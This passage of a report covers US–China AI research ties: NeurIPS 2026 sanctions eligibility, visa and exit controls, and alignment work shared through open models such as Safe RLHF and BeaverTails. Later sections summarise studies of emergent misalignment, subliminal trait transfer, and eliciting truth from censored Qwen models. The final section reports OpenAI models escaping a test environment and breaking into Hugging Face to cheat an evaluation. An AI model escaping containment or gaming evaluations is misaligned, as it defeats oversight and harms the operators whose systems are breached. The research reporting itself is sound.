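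The Treasury once ruled that journals needed permission to edit papers by authors in embargoed countries, but it reversed the ruling in 2004. The reversal allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American engineering society with many journals and conferences, to continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Substantially rewriting a paper, or writing one together with a sanctioned party, could still be a prohibited service, according to Caixin's digest.

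The 2004 decision makes it harder to argue that ordinary peer review is always forbidden. However, it concerned authors living in embargoed countries, whereas the SDN list names particular people and institutions. No court has ruled on whether reviewing their papers counts as a service. In a 2024 settlement with the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, which runs political seminars in the Middle East, OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at public conferences under narrow conditions, such as no payments and no technical assistance. Someone on the SDN list might therefore be allowed to present a paper at a conference that isn't allowed to review it.

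A foundation in this position has good reason to be cautious, because OFAC can fine an organisation that broke the rules by accident, and turning away a few papers would harm the foundation much less than a legal fight. But a conference's lawyers may be more cautious than the law requires.

### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

IEEE had already faced a similar dispute. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing or editing papers, though they could still submit their own. The concern was that showing a Huawei reviewer other people's unpublished technical work might count under export controls as sending controlled technology to the company.

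The China Computer Federation (CCF), China's main society for computer scientists, strongly protested IEEE's restriction on peer review. The Commerce Department, which enforced the export rules, then clarified that they did not cover peer review, and IEEE lifted the restriction within days.

The 2019 restriction limited who could review unpublished papers, while NeurIPS's 2026 restriction limited whose papers the conference could accept. The NeurIPS restriction could have had a much broader effect, since publishing papers matters more to most researchers than reviewing them.

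### NeurIPS in March 2026

NeurIPS released its handbook for the 2026 conference on 23 March. In it, the foundation wrote that it could not accept papers from people representing sanctioned institutions because American law prohibited it from providing them with services, including peer review, editing and publishing. The handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool, which returns companies under the investment ban as well as those on the SDN list. Anyone who looked up Huawei, a previous sponsor of the conference according to The Standard, would have found it there and reasonably concluded that its researchers could not submit.

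CCF responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues if the organisers did not correct the rule. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day and announced plans to remove NeurIPS from its own list, as described in Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an umbrella body for scientific societies that has close ties to the government, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange.

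On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced that it had stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer count papers from that year's conference as representative achievements when researchers applied for CAST projects. According to CAST's *Statement* (2026), the second measure applies only to its own programmes, and CAST still recognises the academic influence of a NeurIPS paper if the relevant Chinese society has evaluated it fairly. Even so, a young researcher could easily take the measure as a warning about what other funders and employers might do.

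Researchers outside China also objected. WIRED counted at least six scholars who had publicly turned down invitations to be area chairs. One was Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had served every year since 2020 and asked why NeurIPS was the only major machine learning venue with such a policy. Two senior researchers at Tencent declined roles too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, refused to review papers.

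NeurIPS at first defended the rule as a legal requirement, but gave way on 27 March. In a notice still in NeurIPS's *2026 Conference*, the organisers apologised for linking to a tool that covered far more restrictions than they had to follow. They blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now excludes only people and institutions on the SDN list, and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with them. NeurIPS explicitly welcomes those the government classes as "Non-SDN", including Huawei and SMIC. The foundation still places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, a small mistake that makes its explanation about poor legal communication more believable.

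It is hard to say how much the boycott itself achieved. The reversal came two days after CCF's call, and the threat was serious. Tsinghua appeared on 390 papers at the 2025 conference, more than any other institution or company, and Chinese authors are similarly prominent at other conferences. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) gives Chinese institutions about 40 percent of author affiliations on that conference's poster papers. NeurIPS could have made up for fewer submissions by accepting a larger share of them, but replacing thousands of reviewers would have been harder. But the foundation was also facing criticism from American researchers, and it could drop the disputed part of the rule without breaking any law.

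Chinese researchers had much less influence through the conference's formal governance. The foundation's 2025 board had no publicly listed member from a mainland Chinese institution, so the researchers could probably best change the policy by withholding their work.

NeurIPS's correction is also less secure than IEEE's. The Commerce Department settled the 2019 IEEE dispute by explaining its rules, but the Treasury has issued no such explanation for NeurIPS. The NeurIPS foundation changed its own reading of the law and could change it again if the Treasury became stricter.

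### After the apology

CAST did not withdraw its measures when NeurIPS apologised. The Wire China reported in April that CAST was still refusing to count the conference's papers, and CAST has not announced a change since. CCF could drop its threat more easily, because it had said it would remove NeurIPS from its recommended list only if the organisers failed to correct the rule.

Chinese researchers had until May to decide whether to submit to NeurIPS. One told The Wire China that the choice was difficult because his co-authors worked at different institutions and companies, each with its own constraints. Another, a former area chair, said that many colleagues had decided against submitting because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Meanwhile, national scientific bodies were asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those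 conferences more competitive. If they grow by drawing researchers away from NeurIPS, Chinese alignment researchers will still have somewhere to publish, but with fewer foreigners present.

However, official disapproval doesn't always affect submissions much. CCF had also downgraded IJCAI, another large AI conference, yet Chinese researchers sent it more papers in 2026 than researchers from any other country did, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending. A downgrade is milder than a boycott, so the comparison is limited, but it suggests that researchers weigh official disapproval against their need to publish.

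NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with further sites in Paris and Atlanta, and it is too early to know how many Chinese researchers will attend or what share of the papers they wrote. The programme does include Liu Tie-Yan, the founding president of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, as an invited speaker at the main site. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first person to give an invited NeurIPS talk while working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute. Liu spent more than twenty years at Microsoft and became a deputy head of its Beijing laboratory.

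Liu is to speak about how AI systems can learn from industrial work, and Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind is to speak the next day about using reinforcement learning to align AI agents with human values. Liu's place on the programme shows that the organisers want prominent Chinese participation and that a senior researcher in Beijing was willing to accept. It is much weaker evidence about the students and junior researchers who depended on CAST's travel money.

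### Researchers from Russia and Iran

Researchers at institutions on the SDN list remained excluded after the apology. WIRED describes the list as mainly for terrorist groups and criminal organisations, but it also includes institutions that do ordinary research, such as Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow with an active machine learning group. The United States added Skoltech in August 2022. Under the revised rule, NeurIPS cannot accept a paper from Skoltech. A paper co-written by researchers at Skoltech and in Paris or Beijing would presumably be ineligible too, since the rule covers everyone affiliated with a listed institution.

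The number of papers the rule has kept out is unknown. Researchers who expect a refusal may never submit, and others may publish under a different affiliation. Excluding Russian and Iranian institutions did not cause a reaction comparable to the one in China. These institutions supply far fewer papers and reviewers than Chinese ones, so they have little to withhold.

Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least say whether it had asked OFAC for exemptions. He has never attended the conference, partly because American visas are so hard for Iranians to get. He would support moving conferences out of the United States, and so would Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York.

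Moving the meeting can help with visas but not with sanctions, as this year's conference in Australia shows. Some researchers have therefore suggested moving the foundation itself abroad. That would remove one American organisation from the process, but the sanctions would still bind every American reviewer and area chair personally.

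## Visas, exit controls and scrutiny of researchers

A researcher in Beijing with a paper accepted at NeurIPS may need permission to leave China, and then a visa from the host country, to attend the conference. A doctorate or a job in the United States requires a different visa, with stricter conditions. Either government can stop the trip, but American rules most affect people who want to stay for years, while Chinese rules now affect some senior people even on short visits.

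### Proclamation 10043

The main American bar on Chinese researchers is the White House's *Proclamation 10043* (May 2020). It covers Chinese nationals seeking to do graduate study or research on an F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visa. It suspends their entry if they have ever studied, worked or done research at an organisation that "implements or supports" China's "military-civil fusion strategy", or if such an organisation funds them now. The proclamation defines that strategy as Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use. It exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, spouses of US citizens, and people in fields that officials decide would not help the strategy.

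The proclamation names no universities. The secretary of state decides who is covered, at his or her "sole discretion", so applicants have had to infer the rule from refusals. China Daily's *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (2021) quotes a handwritten note on one refusal sheet that gave "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology" as the reason. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* relays students' reports that consular officers seemed to base decisions on where an applicant had earned a first degree. If so, an applicant's choice of undergraduate university can rule out an American doctorate in AI safety.

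Zhu also reports in the China Daily article that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, about a fifth of new Chinese enrolments in American graduate programmes in science and engineering. The analysts suggested that the rule could cover 11 civilian universities on the Commerce Department's export control list. They used that list in place of criteria the State Department had not published, so the estimate could be well off.

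The State Department had also revoked about 1,000 visas under the proclamation by the autumn of 2020, according to the immigration law firm Law and Border. The firm also describes a spike in "administrative processing", in which a consulate holds an application for further checks. A long delay can have the same effect as a refusal for someone whose term or fellowship is about to start.

President Biden kept the proclamation, which is still in force and lasts until a president ends it. Its reach may have grown this year. On 10 June 2026 the Defense Department updated its list of "Chinese military companies", which includes Alibaba and Baidu. Law and Border's *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* (2026) warns that ties to a listed company may now lead to a visa refusal, though this is a lawyers' forecast rather than a count of refusals. Alibaba makes the Qwen language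 models, so someone who had worked on their safety could have trouble taking up a postdoctoral post at Berkeley.

Proclamation 10043 covers only F and J visas. Researchers usually attend conferences on a business visitor's visa, and foreign staff at American companies often hold an H-1B, the visa for skilled workers. A Harbin graduate might therefore be able to give a talk in San Diego, or work for OpenAI, without being eligible for a doctorate at an American university. Consular officers can still delay or refuse those visas on other grounds.

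A visa refusal probably does the most damage to later collaboration when it comes at the doctoral stage. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024) reports that 80 percent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, while 90 percent of those who attended in China stayed in China. Many co-authors across the Pacific are former students and advisers, so turning a student away can also prevent later joint research. An alignment student could argue that the work would not help China's military, but officials would first have to agree that alignment can be separated from the rest of AI.

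### Students and staff in 2025 and 2026

President Trump and his officials have taken conflicting positions on Chinese students. In May 2025 his administration ordered consulates to stop scheduling student visa interviews, a pause that lasted into the summer. A few months later he said he would allow 600,000 Chinese students, more than double the number then enrolled, as Higher Ed Dive's *International enrollment is under pressure. How can colleges respond?* recounts. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had vowed to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively". According to The Straits Times' *Bucking base, Trump defends Chinese students in US*, Trump said during his visit to Beijing in May 2026 that it was insulting to tell a country its people were unwelcome in American schools.

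US student visa numbers have reflected the restrictions on foreign students more than the welcome offered to them. Higher Ed Dive's *The state of international enrollment in 6 charts* (2026) reports that the State Department revoked about 8,000 student visas, across all nationalities, in the year after Trump returned to office. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, reports 40,034 student visas for Chinese nationals, down 34 percent from 61,075 in 2024. China's weaker economy and improved universities have contributed to the decline, along with American policy.

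Courts have delayed two further restrictions. The first is a rule, finalised by the Department of Homeland Security in July 2026, that would admit students and exchange visitors for at most four years. Students can currently stay for as long as their course lasts. Many doctorates take longer than four years, so students would have to apply for an extension partway through and could not appeal within the department if it refused. A federal judge in Massachusetts postponed the rule on 14 September, one day before it was to take effect, according to National Law Review's *Court Postpones DHS Fixed-Term Admission Rule for F, J, and I Nonimmigrants* (2026).

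The other is a $100,000 fee that Trump imposed in September 2025 on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) reports that a Massachusetts court struck the fee down on 8 June 2026, holding that it was a tax the president had no power to impose. In July an appeals court refused to restore it while the government appealed. Trump nonetheless extended the fee for a year on 18 September, in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). The government could not collect the fee as of that extension, but it could return because another federal court had upheld it in December 2025.

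The administration has proposed a separate fee of $103,265. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) reports that it would extend to foreign graduates already in the United States. Google could pay that for a researcher it badly wanted, but a small safety nonprofit might not be able to. Fees this large would therefore tend to push foreign alignment researchers towards the large companies, which publish less freely.

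### The China Initiative and after

Many scientists of Chinese origin living in the United States came to see contact with colleagues in China as a legal risk, even when it required no visa. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Many of its university cases were instead about whether a scientist had told a funding agency about Chinese posts or grants. Such ties were common because China had worked to create them. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, traces China's national strategy of overseas recruitment to the Thousand Talents Plan of 2008.

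In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under the Justice Department's China Initiative. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure how scrutiny of researchers affected other scientists. Its survey, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them. The true shares may be lower, because worried people were presumably more willing to answer. The survey also covered science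 in general, not AI specifically.

The same paper used the affiliations on more than 200 million publications to trace which researchers had actually moved, and found a steady rise in returns from the United States to China. Returns were already rising before the China Initiative began in 2018, so the initiative can't account for all of them.

Scrutiny continued after the programme ended. Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* reported in November 2025 that exchanges had become more selective and that many American universities had tightened their compliance checks. Congress was then debating a bill that would have all but barred researchers with any ties to China from federal funding. Even the prospect of such a law gives a professor who depends on federal grants a reason not to take on a co-author at Tsinghua.

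For AI in particular, the evidence comes mostly from interviews. Chinese researchers in the United States told the New York Times that they had visa trouble and feared officials would not let them back in after a trip abroad (republished in The Star as *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025). Employers' politics can also matter. The researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly because of the company's statements about China.

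### Permission to leave China

Chinese state employers have controlled their staff's travel for years. In a BBC report republished by Capital FM, a retired civil servant in Anhui province said that his workplace collected employees' passports around 2018 and still has his. Employees had to explain why they wanted to go abroad, and not all requests were approved. Similar limits have long applied to prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Business Times. A leading professor at a Chinese university may therefore need approval to attend a foreign workshop before applying for a visa.

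In 2026 the government extended these controls to private companies. Bloomberg reported in May that top AI professionals at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek faced limits on foreign travel. In September it reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed Beijing's approval, even for short trips. Officials had begun to notify people individually and planned to add more names.

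The requirement is not a ban, and Bloomberg's account rests on unnamed people familiar with it. Nobody has published how often officials refuse. But the firms involved build China's frontier models, so their staff know things about those models that an academic in Beijing doesn't. An engineer who tests DeepSeek's unreleased systems for deception would be among the most useful people for a foreign alignment researcher to meet. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers.

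Separate exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026, and unlike the approval system they are public. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes two relevant provisions:

- If a citizen commits a crime abroad that endangers national security, the authorities can forbid that person to leave China again for six months to three years after returning.
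- If a citizen breaks the rules on exporting or importing technology, the authorities can impose an exit ban when the violation endangers "industrial or technological security".

The BBC describes the rules more broadly, as applying to anyone the authorities consider a threat to industrial or technological security. On the Associated Press's reading, an engineer who presents published work abroad has broken no export rule and should be safe, but on the BBC's, the engineer could still be at risk if officials saw them as a threat. China's internet regulator says the measures target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

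People often learn of an exit ban only when they apply for documents or try to leave, because they cannot look up their own status. The rights group Safeguard Defenders told the BBC that records mentioning exit bans in the supreme court's database rose from 89 in 2016 to 188,760 in 2025. Those records include civil cases, so the total does not show how many engineers cannot travel. The best-known AI case involves Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that Meta bought for $2 billion before Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal. In March 2026, before the new rules, the authorities reportedly barred its co-founders from leaving China.

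None of these cases involves a known alignment researcher. The Manus founders are entrepreneurs, Bloomberg's report gives no names, and the American visa refusals concern students in many subjects. Alignment researchers at Alibaba or Baidu presumably face the same rules as their colleagues, and those from Harbin presumably face the same visa officers as other applicants from there. A refusal could easily go unreported, however, because the researcher would just miss the meeting and would have good reason not to complain.

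### Thirty to one

In October 2026, newspapers reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had "made the opposite journey", in the words of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* likewise describes one researcher making "the reverse move".

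In Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang examined the NeurIPS 2025 authors in Carnegie China's data. They found one with an American first degree working in China for every 30 with a Chinese first degree working in the United States. The figure does not count journeys, and these researchers may have moved at any time since university.

Because the ratio defines origin by first degree, a Chinese citizen who studied at Berkeley as an undergraduate and then joined Alibaba counts as an American-origin researcher in China. Someone who went from Peking University to a doctorate at Stanford and then home to Tsinghua doesn't appear in the ratio at all, because the first degree and the current job are both in China. Such returnees probably do more than anyone to link the two research communities.

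The ratio also depends on how many people each country trains. Authors with Chinese first degrees made up 57 percent of the sample, and those with American first degrees made up 13 percent. After adjusting for that difference, a Chinese-trained author was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-trained author was to work in China. Carnegie's percentages, combined with earlier figures from the same series, imply roughly 1,500 Chinese-trained authors in the United States and only about 50 American-trained authors in China. The ratio for 2022 was 46 to one, but that edition used a much smaller sample, so part of the apparent change may be chance.

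The share of Chinese-trained researchers working in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Ma and Yang attribute this to better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules, though their data can't separate the two effects. The 2025 figure may understate the effect of recent policy, because many of the researchers decided where to study or work years earlier.

Most researchers who had already settled in the United States stayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies and 40 as professors. Ten had moved to China and three elsewhere, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, which describes those who returned to China as "very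 high impact". The restrictions therefore seem to have reduced new arrivals more than they have driven out established researchers. That would weaken collaboration slowly, as today's professors retire without former students in China.

Few Americans go to China to study or do research, although China wants more of them to come. It has introduced a visa for scientists, and Xi Jinping has invited 100,000 young Americans to visit over five years. The Straits Times' *Should young Americans study in China?* reports that 1,749 American students earned credit for study there in 2023–24, down from more than 11,600 a year before the pandemic.

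### Meeting somewhere else

Conference organisers can respond to visa restrictions by choosing where to meet. NeurIPS held its main 2025 conference in San Diego and added a second site in Mexico City, partly because some researchers had struggled to get American visas. European researchers ran a parallel meeting in Copenhagen, endorsed by the NeurIPS foundation, where authors could present papers that NeurIPS had accepted. For 2026, NeurIPS moved its main site outside the United States.

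A second conference site lets an author present without an American visa, but it also separates attendees. A student from Harbin who presents in Mexico City will not run into a Berkeley professor in San Diego. A single meeting in a third country keeps everyone together, which is one attraction of neutral venues for the small closed dialogues between senior scientists. Singapore also has a growing research community of its own, with two universities now among the top twenty institutions in Carnegie's ranking.

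Moving a meeting out of the United States creates a new problem for Chinese citizens who work there. They can attend a conference in San Diego without crossing a border, but a trip to Singapore means coming back through American immigration, which some of them fear. Meeting in Singapore also doesn't help an Alibaba engineer who can't get permission to leave China. Holding the meeting in Shanghai would solve the engineer's problem if foreign guests are willing to travel there.

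Speakers can avoid crossing either border by giving a talk by video, as Sam Altman did at the 2023 Beijing forum, but they lose informal contact. Chinese rules on exporting technology could still apply to what an engineer tells a foreign audience by video.

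## Exchange through open papers, code and models

Researchers who cannot get a visa or permission to travel can still download each other's work. Much AI research first appears as preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review, often with code and data. Companies such as Meta in California and Alibaba in Hangzhou also release open-weight models. A group in Beijing can therefore read about an American method, rebuild it on a downloaded model, change it and publish the result, and a group in Massachusetts can do the same with Chinese work. This exchange requires no meetings, agreements or correspondence, and it has probably carried more technical alignment work across the Pacific than all the meetings have.

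In training from human feedback, for example, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published the early work, researchers at Peking University changed the method, and American researchers then built on the Chinese version.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning normally needs a programmer to write down a score for the system to maximise, which is hard when people can recognise good behaviour but not define it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people watch pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices, and the system trained to earn a high predicted reward. About an hour of human judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

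The reward model gives each example a score, R, and its predictions follow a rule from 1950s statistics:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The same rule appears in the later papers from Beijing and Massachusetts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began with a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies that now compete. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied the method to a language model, retraining it about once a week on new feedback. Anthropic also published a collection of "red-team" prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers.

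A team at Peking University used those prompts to build *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of human judgements about AI answers. The team took opening questions from Anthropic's collection and one other source, put them to Alpaca, a Stanford chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, and had more than 70 crowdworkers judge the answers. Everything except the human judgements was already available to download.

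The workers first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, checking for 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for an illegal drug, for example, would rank high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. The team released BeaverTails with 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 different pairs, since several people judged each one. Workers agreed on about 82 percent of the safety labels but only 61 to 62 percent of the rankings, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

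### How Safe RLHF separates reward from cost

An assistant that refuses every question is harmless but useless, so a single score for overall quality has to combine two aims that often conflict. The same Peking University group separated these aims in a method called Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback). Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, found that crowdworkers also agreed more often when they judged the two separately. They agreed on 69 percent of helpfulness judgements and 67 percent of safety judgements, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

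Safe RLHF trains two models on these judgements. The reward model, R, learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model, C, learns from the harmlessness rankings and from the safe or unsafe labels, which teach it to give harmful answers a score above zero and harmless ones a score below zero. The language model then trains on this problem:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The researchers choose the constant d, and a larger d makes the limit on cost stricter.

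Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, because they could not practically enforce the stricter rule with reinforcement learning. This compromise is weaker because many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

To solve the problem, the method combines the two averages into one quantity:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: −E[R(x, y)] + λ(E[C(x, y)] + d)

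Training alternates between updating θ, the language model's parameters, and λ, which sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, shifting training toward safety, and falls when the cost is well below it, shifting training toward helpfulness. The team also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and safety as well.

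After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53 percent for Alpaca to 2.5 percent for the final model, Beaver-v3. Human judges and GPT-4 also rated its answers more helpful, so a closed American model helped to grade a Chinese alignment method. These are large improvements, but the team assembled the test prompts itself, the model had only seven billion parameters, and each test was a single question and answer rather than a conversation. The group released its data and training code, so others could check and change the method.

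### Who used the Chinese method and data

The clearest American follow-up comes from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with a co-author at Sony AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) kept the separate reward and cost models but objected that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model stays within the cost limit. Their method trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost, then measures the average cost on held-out data and adds a margin for sampling error. If the result is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

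The researchers can choose in advance how small the chance of passing an unsafe model should be. However, the cost model defines "unsafe", so a dangerous model could still pass if the cost model fails to recognise some kind of harm. The idea had passed from the United States to China and back, and the team tested the method on models from both countries, using two of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Meta's Llama models.

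Other groups used Peking University's trained models as well as its ideas. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used the released reward and cost models to score answers, and *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) used them as stand-ins for human judgement. Both papers compared their methods with the first Beaver model. Reusing the models saved the expense of hiring annotators, but it also means that several papers share any blind spots in the original cost model.

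Researchers have kept revising Safe RLHF. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost in a batch exceeds the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes the memory and computing power needed to train three models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2026) proves that two new versions converge on a solution, even for conversations with no fixed length. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) goes further by requiring every version of the model that runs during training to stay within the safety limits, including versions that exist only to collect feedback.

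Developers have used BeaverTails separately from the training method, mainly for guard models, which check an AI system's inputs or outputs for harmful content. The American games company Roblox tested its Roblox Guard 1.0 on the dataset (*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, 2025). *ThinkGuard* (2025) used BeaverTails as its main training data. It also lists Meta's Llama Guard 2 among earlier users, but that claim needs a better source because the same sentence includes Anthropic's 2022 data, which is older than BeaverTails.

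Open release also helps people with bad intentions. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their red-team data to train a model with reversed objectives, so that it seeks out harm. They published the data anyway and asked people not to use it this way, though a research group can do little else once its files are public.

### Chinese models in Western experiments

In 2023 the Peking University team had to build on an American model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers in the United States and Europe regularly ran alignment experiments on Chinese models. Some chose them because they needed to see or change a model's internals, while others wanted to study the Chinese models' own behaviour.

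In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. To study how the misalignment develops, the team needed a model with open weights, so they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and tested it every ten steps during training.

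Models trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps. They kept improving at the coding task as the misalignment grew, so stopping training early would not be a simple fix. The team also trained Qwen's base version, which had not yet been through alignment training, and it became misaligned too, so the effect does not depend on a developer's particular alignment methods. However, the base model answered every question with code, and the researchers had to present their questions as part of a web application. This makes its exact rate of misalignment hard to interpret.

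The models' Chinese origin mattered more in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026), whose authors include researchers at Harvard, the Warsaw University of Technology and Anthropic. Researchers testing whether they can make a dishonest model tell the truth usually have to train one to lie first, and its lies may be unrealistically easy to detect. Alibaba's Qwen3 models already give false answers in many cases when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they contain the information.

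The team had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions, then built its test by combining 90 of those that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately with more than 1,500 associated facts. Three techniques worked best: letting the model continue a text instead of replying as an assistant, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it on honesty in unrelated subjects. The strongest techniques also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but no technique removed all the false answers. When asked to judge its own answers, a censored model spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did.

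The model is doing what its developer trained it to do, but not what a user who wants an accurate answer intends, so whether this censorship counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions matter. It still resembles the problem that worries alignment researchers, in which a system has accurate information but gives people a different answer. A laboratory in China would have found it very hard to publish the same study.

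The team left out one model that combines work from both countries, a version of R1 that DeepSeek made by distillation, training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. It gave far fewer false answers than R1, possibly because Llama had not been censored in the same way.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, trained only on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time.

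The team used the small model Qwen2.5-7B to test whether traits also pass between unrelated models. Traits mostly did not pass between Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, because the effect depended on teacher and student having the same starting point. Developers who swap data between unrelated models may therefore run less of this risk than two groups that start from the same Qwen model. This conclusion is tentative, since the test between Qwen and GPT covered animal preferences and not misalignment.

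### Counting Llama and Qwen

WIRED tried to measure this exchange in its analysis of the NeurIPS 2025 papers. It found Meta's Llama models in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen in 63 papers with authors at American organisations. It also found the transformer, the network design that Google researchers invented and nearly all language models now use, in 292 papers with Chinese authors.

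These figures count papers that use or discuss a technology from the other country. Like the co-authorship count, they cover all of machine learning, not just safety. They don't separate papers that study a model in depth from papers that include it as one of ten comparisons. The transformer figure looks low for such a common technology, which suggests the search missed papers whose authors took it for granted.

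The higher figure for Llama, 106 against 63, also doesn't show that Chinese researchers rely more on American models than American researchers do on Chinese ones, because WIRED gives no totals for papers with Chinese or American authors. Both figures do suggest that borrowing is common, even though only 141 papers that year had authors in both countries.

Outside research, Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). One person or automated system can download a model many times, so Qwen must have far fewer users.

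### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, used a Chinese open-weight model in an emergency. It had discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later disclosed that its models were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment and were looking for material that would help them cheat in an evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, a powerful model that the company used only internally carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

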